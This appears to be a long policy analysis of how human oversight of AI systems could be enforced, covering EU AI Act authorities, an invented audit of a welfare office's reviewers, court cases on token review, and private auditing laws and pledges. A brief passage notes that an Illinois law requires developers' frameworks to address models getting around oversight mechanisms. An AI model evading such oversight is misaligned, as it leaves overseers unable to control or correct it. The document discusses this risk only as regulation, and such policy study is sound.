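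The main argument for giving one body the powers to investigate and punish is the same as the argument for having an observer: findings get lost between bodies. A separate enforcer would also have to learn the case from the beginning, while the operator's reviewers went on confirming flags. The AI Office has both powers, and the Court of Justice can review what it does.

A deadline can reduce the number of cases lost when one body refers them to another. The European Commission's *Article 75* is a useful model. When a national authority refers a suspected infringement to the AI Office, the AI Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or giving reasons for not doing so. An enforcer under such a rule could still decline to act, but it would have to explain why by the deadline.

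A reasonable compromise is to separate the functions inside one observer. Inspectors would collect the evidence and propose a sanction, and a panel whose members took no part in the investigation would hear the operator and decide. This would also satisfy Laux's preference for collective decisions. It doesn't fully solve the problem of candour, because the reviewer still talks to the institution that may punish her employer. To protect her candour, the statute would have to bar the use of her statements against her personally, except perhaps where she lied or deliberately broke the rules.

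### Four possible structures

The observer could be one national authority, a set of units inside existing sector regulators, a central body that audits those regulators, or an international body. Stix discusses versions of several of these and weighs their advantages without ranking them.

A single national authority resembles Stix's "one big investigator", with teams for particular subjects. People would know where to complain, and scarce specialists could work together. The authority could compare a welfare office with a tax office and find that one gives its reviewers four times as long as the other. Its weakness is that inspectors may not know the work they inspect. An inspector who understands benefit claims may have no idea how long a radiologist needs for a head scan. Stix also thinks a larger institution might adapt to new problems less easily than a network of independent ones.

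Units inside sector regulators would start with knowledge of their sector. Health inspectors know how hospitals work, and bank supervisors have long experience with credit departments. EU law already leans toward this arrangement, since the official summary of the European Commission's *Article 74* refers to different market surveillance authorities for different types of high-risk system. But every unit would need its own specialists in testing overseers, and two units might apply different standards to the same hiring software in a bank and a hospital. Some operators would also be missed, since a welfare office, for example, may have no sector regulator that regularly visits it.

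A central body could leave the audits to the sector regulators and check their quality. Stix suggests something similar for a European AI agency, which might investigate the private firms that assess AI products, so that they all meet equally high standards. If the sector regulators carried out 200 oversight audits a year, the central body might repeat ten of them and compare the results. It would need few staff, and a regulator that had grown too friendly with its hospitals would know that someone might redo its work. But the central body would be distant from the reviewers. A claimant with a complaint would still have to rely on the sector regulator, and the central body might discover a weak audit only a year later.

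An international body makes the most sense for providers that sell the same system in many countries. It could examine the system once, and no single government could easily pressure it. Stix warns that a few rich countries could dominate such a body and drown out the concerns of others, and that founding states tend to expect their own nationals on the staff. She distinguishes AI that operates across borders, such as self-driving cars, from AI in one country's public services. The welfare office's system is of the second kind, and few governments would welcome foreign inspectors questioning their civil servants.

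The amended AI Act mixes these structures. The AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The AI Office supervises an organisation that uses a system under its authority only if that organisation is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the Office.

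This division could split the welfare case between two authorities. If the software company built the screening system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the welfare office. Suppose the reviewers miss errors partly because the screen hides the evidence and partly because they have too little time. Each authority would then see only one of the two causes. The national authority could refer the problem with the screen to the AI Office, but might wait up to four months to learn whether the AI Office will act.

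A national authority looks like the best starting point for oversight in public services, mainly because every operator would have an inspector. It could borrow experts from the regulators for hospitals and banks. An international body could inspect the providers, whose products differ little between countries, but staffing and workload are local matters.

### An audit of the welfare office

An invented audit shows how these powers work together. It takes place in 2031, after the office's deadline of August 2030. A national observer has all four groups of powers, and a separate panel decides on sanctions.

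In March a claimant complains that the office stopped her benefit over income she had correctly reported. A charity that advises her attaches eleven similar cases. An ordinary appeal could deal with one mistake, but twelve with the same cause suggest that nobody is reading the files. The observer looks up the office in its register, sees that it has five reviewers for 10,000 flags a month, and decides to inspect.

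It doesn't write to the office first, because an order to preserve the logs would reveal that inspectors are coming. They deliver the order at the door instead, together with a formal decision that lists what the observer wants:

- the log of when reviewers opened and closed each file in the past six months;
- rosters, daily targets, training records and written instructions;
- appeals against stopped payments, with their outcomes;
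- the software company's instructions for overseers, and the office's correspondence with the company.

The team consists of two inspectors, a data analyst and a retired benefits reviewer whom the observer has hired as an expert. They question the five reviewers one by one, without managers present. Then they talk to the team leader, the manager who set the staffing level and the employee who deals with the software company.

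The observer could clear the office after the visit. The logs might show that reviewers spend longer on difficult files, regularly reject flags and have time left over at the end of the month. The twelve cases might all come from one faulty tax record. The observer would then close the case, tell the office about the record and explain to the claimant how to appeal. She should be able to challenge the closure in court, since otherwise only the office could contest the observer's decisions.

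In this case the logs look bad because reviewers closed half of the files in under a minute. They explain that they have a target of 100 files a day and spend much of their time on letters and phone calls. Confirming a flag takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation. The screen shows a risk score, but the evidence behind it is in a different program, which most reviewers stopped opening months ago. The manager says she asked twice for more staff and received none.

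These facts suggest poor oversight but don't measure it, so the expert and two colleagues re-examine files from one month. The reviewers had rejected 400 flags and confirmed 9,600. The experts check all 400 rejections and find that 300 were right. They also check a random sample of 480 confirmed flags and find 35 that the reviewers should have rejected. Applied to all 9,600, that rate gives about 700 missed errors. The reviewers therefore caught 300 of about 1,000 errors, a detection rate of 30 per cent. Given the sample's size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 25 and 39 per cent. At 12 minutes per file, the exercise takes 176 hours.

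The observer sends its preliminary findings and supporting evidence to the office, with the reviewers' names removed. The office has 14 days to respond. It disputes eight of the 35 files, and the experts accept that they were wrong about five, because the claimants had failed to report a change of address. With 30 missed errors in the sample, the estimate of missed errors for the month falls to 600 and the detection rate rises to a third, but it is still hard to call the review effective.

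The panel hears the office and issues a corrective order. Within three months, the office must give reviewers an average of 12 minutes per flag, the time the experts needed. It can choose how, for example by employing 17 reviewers, or by keeping the present five and limiting the system to the 3,000 strongest suspicions a month. Rejecting a flag must take no more effort than confirming one. If the office misses the deadline, it must stop using the system to select claims until it complies. The panel does not impose a fine for now, partly because the money would come from the same public budget that pays for reviewers.

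Past mistakes are harder to correct. Re-examining every flag that the reviewers confirmed over six months would cover 57,600 files and take one reviewer 11,520 hours, or 96 months of work. The panel instead orders the office to write in plain language to everyone whose payment it stopped in that period, and to re-examine each case on request. Some people who wrongly lost money won't reply.

The software company shares responsibility with the office for the hidden evidence. If the company falls under the national observer, the inspectors open a second case and ask for the company's design documents and user tests. If it falls under the AI Office, they refer the matter there.

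The office appeals to a court. It argues that 480 files are too few and that the observer has no power to decide how many people a public body employs. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge considers whether the observer kept to its powers, gave the office a fair hearing and reasoned properly from the evidence, but doesn't repeat the audit. Suppose she accepts the sample because, even on the reading most favourable to the office, most errors go undetected. She also accepts that the observer may require enough time per file, because the order leaves the office free to reduce the number of flags. But she sends the figure of 12 minutes back to the observer, because the panel never explained why simple and complicated flags should take equally long.

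The panel replaces it with two figures, one for each kind of flag. Six months later the inspectors return unannounced, draw a new sample and question the reviewers again. The woman who complained in March has meanwhile asked for her file to be re-examined. The observer has no power to award her the benefit. That decision stays with the office and, if she appeals, the court.

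## The view that existing regulators are enough

In the welfare office example, a new authority carried out the audit. One objection is that an existing regulator could have done the same work. EU countries already have inspectors who can enter premises without warning, regulators who have supervised the same banks and hospitals for decades, and courts that review the regulators' decisions. On this view, a new authority would mostly request the same files that existing regulators do.

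People who hold this view are usually discussing enforcement of the AI Act in general, and few have an observer of human oversight in mind. When Germany passed its law implementing the Act in the summer of 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of the country's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision to keep proven sector supervisors. In its press statement *KI-MIG*, it warned against duplicate structures and diverging standards, and asked for lean procedures instead of new administrative channels. Its members know the current authorities well and have an interest in keeping them. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, likewise plans to coordinate its new AI duties closely with its ongoing supervision of banks and insurers, according to a release that the software company DATEV republished.

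The argument for relying on existing regulators goes beyond avoiding paperwork, since a separate observer could issue orders that undermine theirs. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, and people review the refusals. The time reviewers need depends on how often the system is wrong, so a regulator that examines both can choose the cheaper remedy. It might tell the bank to replace the system and leave the review desk as it is. In the same month, an observer that examined only the reviewers might order the bank to hire ten more, and obeying one order would make the other pointless.

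Whether the view is right depends largely on how far each existing authority can see into a reviewer's working day.

### Market surveillance authorities

These national authorities do most of the enforcement under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can demand the provider's documents, data and source code, monitor an AI system remotely, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them.

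Most of these powers concern the product. At the welfare office, an inspector could learn from the provider's documents how accurate the screening system was in tests and that the evidence for each flag is in a separate program. The documents wouldn't show that most reviewers stopped opening that program months ago.

The authority can also check whether the operator assigned competent and trained overseers, because the Act requires this too. It can ask the operator who oversees the system and how they were prepared, and it can inspect without notice. The AI Office has a right to question employees, but Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which sets the minimum powers of these authorities, doesn't list a similar one. National law can add it. Without it, an inspector who finds that a reviewer closed a file after 40 seconds may have to ask the reviewer's manager why, instead of the reviewer.

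Ireland's new law shows what a national authority may look like. According to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework*, authorised officers can inspect without notice and issue a contravention notice when they reasonably suspect an infringement of the Act. They can issue a prohibition notice if a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An officer enforcing Article 26 could issue a contravention notice over an understaffed review desk.

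Some existing regulators do know their sectors. Ireland has given the job of supervising AI to 15 existing bodies, including the central bank for financial services, and Finland has chosen authorities for energy, transport and medicines, among others. But many high-risk uses, such as recruitment and public benefits, have no obvious sector regulator, and governments have often assigned them to whichever technical agency was available. The tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists communications regulators as the main authority in Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia, and the national cybersecurity agency in Italy. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency, known for regulating electricity, telephone and rail networks, now supervises certain AI systems in personnel management and education. Its inspectors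 would have as much to learn about benefit claims as those of a new observer.

The German arrangement also weakens the promise that each company will deal with one familiar supervisor. BaFin covers only AI directly connected with regulated financial business. A bank's loan reviewers therefore fall under BaFin, while the people who check its hiring software fall under the Federal Network Agency. The two regulators could disagree about how much time a reviewer needs, although a coordination centre at the Network Agency is supposed to help them agree.

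Greece has dealt with one weakness of such networks, which is that complaints can get lost between authorities. Mondaq's *Greece Adopts National Law Implementing The EU AI Act* describes a single complaints system at the data protection authority, which is also the main authority for the high-risk uses in Annex III. A sector authority that receives a complaint has 30 days to decide whether it is responsible for the case and 60 days to report on its progress. If it misses these deadlines, the data protection authority may take over the case, decide it and impose the sanction.

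### Which states have an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission marked three of those eight as awaiting a final decision.

As of 17 June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify products. Twelve had made partial progress and six had designated neither. Greece and Germany passed their laws in July. On 9 November, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article drawing on Politico, reported that 16 states were still late. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia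 had no authority, and ten others had made provisional choices awaiting formal approval. That leaves eleven states with a final designation 15 months after the deadline.

The sources disagree about individual countries. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Hungarian government decree that names the minister for enterprise development, yet Hungary is among the six in November. It also cites a Danish law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor. The counts may be based on different things, such as national laws in one case and formal notifications to the Commission in the other. The disagreement leaves it unclear where someone in Denmark could complain.

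Some governments wanted more time. A working paper of the Council of the EU (2026) records Irish support for considering a German suggestion to extend the deadline or hold off infringement proceedings for a while. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs, told ERR News (*European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*) that Estonia might take the necessary decisions at the start of the next parliament. She partly blamed the EU for rewriting its rules in the meantime, and said she would prefer one central supervisor for the whole EU, which would be a new body rather than an existing national regulator.

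These delays weaken the view, but they don't prove that an observer would be better, because a government that has taken more than a year to choose among its existing agencies would probably take longer to build a new one.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Every member state has named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities, ombudsmen and equality bodies. Hungary and Latvia named one each, while Belgium, Germany and Spain named 20. These bodies may request any documentation created or maintained under the AI Act if they need it to fulfil their own mandate.

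That covers the provider's technical file and the system's logs. It probably doesn't cover rosters or daily targets, because the Act doesn't require anyone to write those down. An equality body could use the logs to see that the system flags single mothers twice as often as other claimants. To find out why the reviewers kept confirming those flags, it would have to rely on its ordinary powers, which vary by country. Latvia's only designated body, the ombudsman, may be better placed than most, since ombudsmen investigate how public offices treat people.

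### The EU's own institutions and the AI Office

The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies, and it can fine them. It also enforces data protection law against them, so it could examine in a single case both a Commission department's AI system and the officials who review its output.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls oversight effective if the human's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Checking for that effect would come close to measuring the detection rate. But the document offers no legal interpretation, and the EDPS has no authority over a national welfare office.

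The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Evaluating a model provides no information about the people who review its output in a hospital or a benefits office.

The AI Office can investigate human overseers mainly where a company uses a system it built on its own general-purpose model. EU law comes closest to having a single observer in these cases. If such a company used its system to rank job applicants, for example, the Office could examine the software, inspect the personnel department and question the recruiters who are supposed to check the rankings.

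### Cases on token review

Data protection law offers the best evidence that existing institutions can catch sham oversight. It restricts fully automated decisions, so a company accused of making one has good reason to point to an employee who took part. Courts and authorities have had to decide whether that employee influenced the outcome at all.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on connected cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers from Britain and Portugal after its software found signs of fraud. It argued that a specialist risk team had looked into the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges rejected the argument because Uber had not shown what its employees actually did, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. They concluded that the human contribution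 was little more than symbolic, so the deactivations counted as automated decisions. The court ordered Uber to explain them to the drivers or pay 4,000 euros for each day of delay. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied properly and put the accumulated penalty at 584,000 euros.

Ola's drivers wanted to know how the company used their data. The appeal court found that Ola used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about work and pay, and ordered the company to disclose how. A lower court had found that Ola deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. Because the Ola case is mostly about missing human review, the Uber case is the better precedent for review that is only nominal.

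In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, 2.6 million euros. Foodinho's system gave each rider a score that determined how early they could book shifts, and riders had no proper way to have a human look at a decision, to give their side or to contest it. A month later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary 2.5 million euros over a similar system. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho again, for 5 million euros, in a case that began with reports that the company had deactivated the account of a rider who had died in a road accident on a delivery. It also banned Foodinho from using the riders' facial recognition data. The second, larger fine suggests that the first one changed too little.

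The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on credit scoring in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it gave her only general information, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The Court worried that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. It imposed no sanction because its task was to interpret the law, and the case went back to the German court.

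Outside the courtroom, the EDPS similarly advises organisations to treat a system as though it decided alone when people rely heavily on its suggestions. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether a suspect went into custody or onto a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool.

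The cases show that a court can test a claim of human involvement without a new institution. The Uber judgment also contains a useful rule on evidence, because the company lost when it couldn't explain what its reviewers did. If an authority applied the same rule to the welfare office, the burden would be on the office to show that its reviewers weren't careless.

But the test in data protection law is only whether a human took part in the decision, and the welfare office might pass it. Its reviewers rejected 400 flags in a month and gave written reasons for each. A judge could reasonably find that their review was more than symbolic, even though they missed most of the system's errors. The claimant's best hope would be the SCHUFA judgment, under which the flag itself might count as the decision because the reviewers confirm 96 per cent of flags. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies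 when the same office produces and reviews the flag, since SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations.

None of these authorities or courts measured how many errors the reviewers caught. They didn't need to, because a reviewer who does nothing catches none. The precedents offer little help with the much harder task of judging a reviewer who reads half of each file.

### The Irish Council's objections

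In February 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote to the European Commission that enforcement would be weak. ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022) objected in particular that the draft gave authorities much weaker powers than general product law did. The final Act addresses some of these objections.

| What ICCL asked for in 2022 | The Act as adopted |
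|---|---|
| Unannounced inspections, entry to premises and reverse engineering, with remote inspections | The Act applies general product law, which contains these powers, and lets authorities inspect and reverse-engineer remotely |
| Formal complaints, with deadlines and a role for the complainant | Anyone may complain, but the Act sets no deadline and gives the complainant no role |
| A remedy in court against providers and operators | The Act adds a right to an explanation from the operator for many high-risk decisions, but no general right to sue |
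| Reports of near misses as well as serious incidents | Providers report only serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Less reliance on providers' own assessments | Providers still assess most of the uses in Annex III themselves |

The objection about inspection powers is therefore out of date, and Irish law now explicitly provides for unannounced inspections and reverse engineering. National laws have weakened the objection about complaints, though it still applies to the EU text. An Irish authority must assess each complaint and then act on it, pass it on or dismiss it, for example as frivolous or trivial. Individuals also have some access to the courts. When the ban on AI tools that produce non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission said people could enforce it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated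 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The gap in reporting near misses matters for human oversight. At the welfare office, nobody would have to report wrongly stopped benefits that reviewers restore after a phone call, although a hundred such calls a month would be a clear sign that the review doesn't work.

ICCL's objection about staff has held up best. The Commission had estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time employees to supervise the Act, and ICCL thought this far too few. If a complete audit of an office's human oversight takes 500 hours, including the 176 hours for re-examining files, an authority with 25 employees, each working 1,600 hours a year on nothing else, could carry out 80 audits a year. An authority with one employee could carry out three. The same people would also have to deal with banned practices, chatbots that don't identify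 themselves and every other high-risk requirement. Even TÜV-Verband, which supports the German arrangement, says the Federal Network Agency needs enough staff and equipment to do the job from the start.

An observer would face the same shortage of money and specialists as existing regulators. But a parliament would have to give it a budget for checking overseers, whereas a regulator with many other duties can neglect this one without anyone noticing. A unit inside an existing regulator would address the same concern if it had its own budget and had to report how many review desks it had inspected.

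### No enforcement record yet

Nobody can say how well the existing authorities enforce human oversight, because the high-risk duties haven't begun. Neither defenders nor critics of the current system can cite a case in which an authority made an operator improve its review or ignored a poor one.

A first test may come from publishing. Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest have had to disclose this. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes an exception for text that has gone through human editorial review and for which someone takes responsibility. A news site that publishes 300 machine-written articles a day and employs one editor will want to rely on this exception. An authority would then have to decide whether skimming an article for 90 seconds counts as review, a question very similar to the one about the benefit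 files.

For high-risk systems, the best preview is a guideline from AESIA, the dedicated AI supervision agency that Spain set up in 2023. The guideline (AESIA, 2025) explains how providers and operators can meet Article 14. It isn't binding, but the agency that wrote it is likely to inspect them. One of the guideline's two running examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family in need should receive, so it is unusually relevant to the welfare office.

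AESIA recommends that a person approve each decision in high-risk uses before it takes effect, even when there are many, because the harm may be difficult to reverse afterwards. Baum and Laux, by contrast, think Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system. A Spanish operator would be prudent to follow the agency, although recorded approvals alone would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

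Two other recommendations would produce better evidence. The system should record both what it proposed and what the person decided, so that an inspector can find the override rate within minutes. The provider should also build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately generates wrong outputs. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income, and the official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct figure. The operator runs these tests before launch and during training. AESIA wants them only in a test environment, since a planted error in live work could do harm. But officials who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do when they are busy with live cases.

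The guideline ends with a list of 32 documents that would help to show compliance. Twenty-four describe how the system and its interface meet the Act's other requirements, such as data quality, logging and accuracy. The remaining eight cover the governance model, the forced-error function, and the approval procedure, including how to stop the system. The list includes the manual for the forced-error function but not the officials' scores, the number of cases each official handles, or the time available for each case. The welfare office could assemble all 32 documents while its reviewers continued to close files in under a minute.

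AESIA said it would update the guideline once the Omnibus had passed. Adding the test scores and the time per case would take two more lines.

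## The view that private auditors and invited evaluators are enough

The Commission's highest estimate of the staff a member state would need for the whole AI Act is 25 employees. A supervisory authority of that size could carry out about 80 full audits of human oversight a year. If a country had 4,000 organisations using high-risk AI systems, the authority would need 50 years to audit each one once. Auditing all 4,000 every year would take 1,250 full-time auditors, 50 times the Commission's estimate.

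Private firms could hire that many people because the organisations they audit would pay them. Supporters of private auditing can also argue that much of the skill in testing AI is outside government, and that a company will show more to an evaluator it trusts than to an inspector who may fine it. Two academic proposals for such audits still keep a large role for the state. The agreement that six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 leaves nearly everything to the companies.

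### Audits on the financial model

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues argue in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* that no single body can enforce safety rules on every organisation that uses highly automated systems. They propose a system modelled on financial auditing, in which a company keeps its books by common rules, an outside auditor examines them and investors rely on the auditor's opinion. They say the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, made listed companies adopt common accounting principles within 18 months of the principles' introduction in 1973. They also say people now trust audited accounts except in cases of fraud such as Enron.

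For AI, interested parties would agree on how to turn existing laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that let an auditor answer "compliant" or "non-compliant". A company would have to assess a system's risks before using it, record what the system does, and obey the law wherever it operates.

The records matter most for human oversight. Falco and colleagues model them on aircraft flight recorders, and they expect a medical device to log every keypress with the time. A similar recorder at the welfare office would show how often reviewers opened the program that contains the evidence. The records would cover near misses as well as accidents, and researchers could study them in anonymous form.

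Rules with a yes-or-no answer may be weak or demanding. The welfare office would easily pass a rule requiring it to train its reviewers, but it would probably fail one requiring those reviewers to catch at least 70 per cent of planted errors. How demanding the rules are depends largely on who writes them, and a process that needs consensus would presumably give the audited companies a say.

Private auditors can't punish anyone, so Falco and colleagues look to insurers, courts and government agencies for enforcement. An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital's diagnostic system unless it has an independent audit and continuous logs. This should work where mistakes lead to large claims, since the insurer may have to pay when a radiologist misses a bleed. It would do little for benefit claimants, because so few of them appeal that an insurer would have hardly anything to lose.

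Courts would decide how much care the use of AI requires. If a self-driving car killed a pedestrian its sensors had missed, a judge might hold that the company should have kept a "guardian driver" in the front seat, ready to take over. That ruling would make human oversight a legal duty without a new statute. But Falco and colleagues also describe a medical doctrine, "competent human intervention", that has moved liability from the makers of devices to the professionals who use them. Under such a doctrine, a company might appoint an overseer mainly to take the blame. Another possibility they mention is compensation without proof of fault, as for workplace injuries, which would give companies less reason to hide their mistakes.

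Falco and colleagues suggest that government agencies could offer tax incentives for audits before requiring them, and that regulators could fine or close organisations that break the rules. They also want a national oversight board in each industry to settle doubtful cases, and suggest that auditors could one day need a licence, which they might lose for misconduct. Their proposal therefore combines private inspection with public enforcement. It concentrates on systems that act on their own decisions in fields such as healthcare and transport, so a benefits system whose flags need a person's confirmation is at the edge of its scope.

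### Auditors whom the company did not hire

Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, puts little trust in audits that a company controls. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), she objects that companies usually audit a system before launch, focus more on its users than on the people it affects, and rarely publish the results. She wants to strengthen auditors from civil society groups, law firms, journalism and academia, who have no contract with the company and often represent an affected group. Some companies have sued such auditors or invoked anti-hacking laws to stop them from gathering data.

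Raji's plan has three parts. A national system for reporting incidents would show which AI systems to audit first. An independent audit oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise the process. Regulators would then arrange for certified auditors to access companies' data, and the companies would have to allow it. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, share the access it already has by law. The agency also had an incident database, a process for vetting auditors and the means to enforce the rules.

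The plan would considerably strengthen the charity that helped the claimant in the welfare example. Without access to the office's files, the charity can collect letters from claimants, much as some researchers ask users to donate their data, and show that the office wrongly stopped many payments. It can't tell how many errors the reviewers caught, because claimants never receive a letter when a reviewer rejects the flag against them. With access, the charity could estimate the detection rate as the observer's experts did.

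The office could object that the charity takes the claimants' side. Taking their side gives the charity a reason to search hard for missed errors, but also to count doubtful cases as errors. The board's standards would have to address this, for example by requiring a second opinion on every file the office disputes. Raji conceded in 2021 that algorithm auditing had no professional code of conduct and no agreed standard of thoroughness. She wanted to begin anyway, because the people AI was harming could not wait for the profession to mature.

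### The laws and promises of 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to examine how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

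California adopted two laws on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to having internal controls on its most capable models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to supervise the other three (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants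 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. Anthropic had made the promise earlier that month.

### Who chooses and pays

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. A developer can't promise a bonus for a favorable report, but it can hire a more agreeable firm the following year. If the welfare office hired an auditor on the same terms, a 500-hour annual audit at 100 euros an hour would cost 50,000 euros. A firm that hoped to keep the work for five years would depend on the office's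 goodwill for 250,000 euros in fees.

California also lets the assessed party pay. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verification organisation to charge reasonable market rates if the fee doesn't depend on its conclusions. The state must also work out when to suspend or end an organisation's designation, taking into account conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

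The legislature loosened the rules on auditors changing jobs as it worked on AB 1405. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the final summary, the bill bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. It also bars audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. That test might still exclude someone who left the company in March and returned as its auditor in June, but the state would have to argue each case.

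The Accord leaves the choice entirely to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories will meet to develop standards and best practices, so the companies will write much of what they are audited against. California's working groups on standards must include safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these provide little guidance on how to judge a developer's handling of catastrophic risk.

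Falco and colleagues expect reputation to keep auditors honest, since a firm that approves a system looks bad when the system fails. This is plausible for self-driving cars, whose crashes make the news. An auditor that approved the welfare office would put its reputation at little risk, because hardly anyone would learn that the reviewers missed most errors.

### What the auditor sees

Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The law also grants access to "materials", which doesn't obviously include a right to question employees.

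The statute limits the audit to the section on the developer's published safety framework, its reports on new models and the accuracy of its statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the whole law, but it leaves out the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report for a year in which the developer punished an employee for speaking out.

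In California, neither the text of SB 813 nor the official summary of AB 1405 provides for access to a company's records. Auditors who register under AB 1405 take on fees and duties and risk removal from the register. Raji's plan would give certified auditors access to the data in return.

Diakopoulos distinguishes several levels of access. An auditor may only be able to give a model inputs and see its outputs, or may also see its parameters and source code, or the data and procedures behind it. The Accord doesn't specify which level an evaluator gets. Diakopoulos adds that an audit may need access to more than one organisation, because companies build applications on other companies' models. An evaluator invited by OpenAI could study its model thoroughly and still have no right to enter a hospital that uses it.

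Embedded evaluators may be better placed than any other private auditors to see how oversight works from day to day. Someone who works in the building for months can notice, for example, that nobody reads the alerts on a Friday afternoon. The American plan for independent examiners inside AI companies, which borrows from bank supervision, offers the same advantage. But a company can remove an embedded evaluator by breaking the pledge that let them in, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

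### Whether anyone examines the overseers

The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry them out. The developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms while the company uses it internally, and the auditor will check whether the company follows that framework. But no provision requires the auditor to find out whether the engineer monitoring a model's activity would notice if something went wrong.

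The Accord's wording is slightly closer to the question, since it calls for the outside evaluator to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Where people do the monitoring, an evaluator could read this as including tests of those people, for instance by staging an incident and timing the response. But the company could just as easily limit the evaluator to its software.

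SB 813 has the widest reach because it applies to AI systems of every kind. A California benefits office could ask a verification organisation to measure its reviewers' detection rate. But the law expressly makes hiring one optional, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the framework's aim as providing an independent way to check whether safeguards work as intended.

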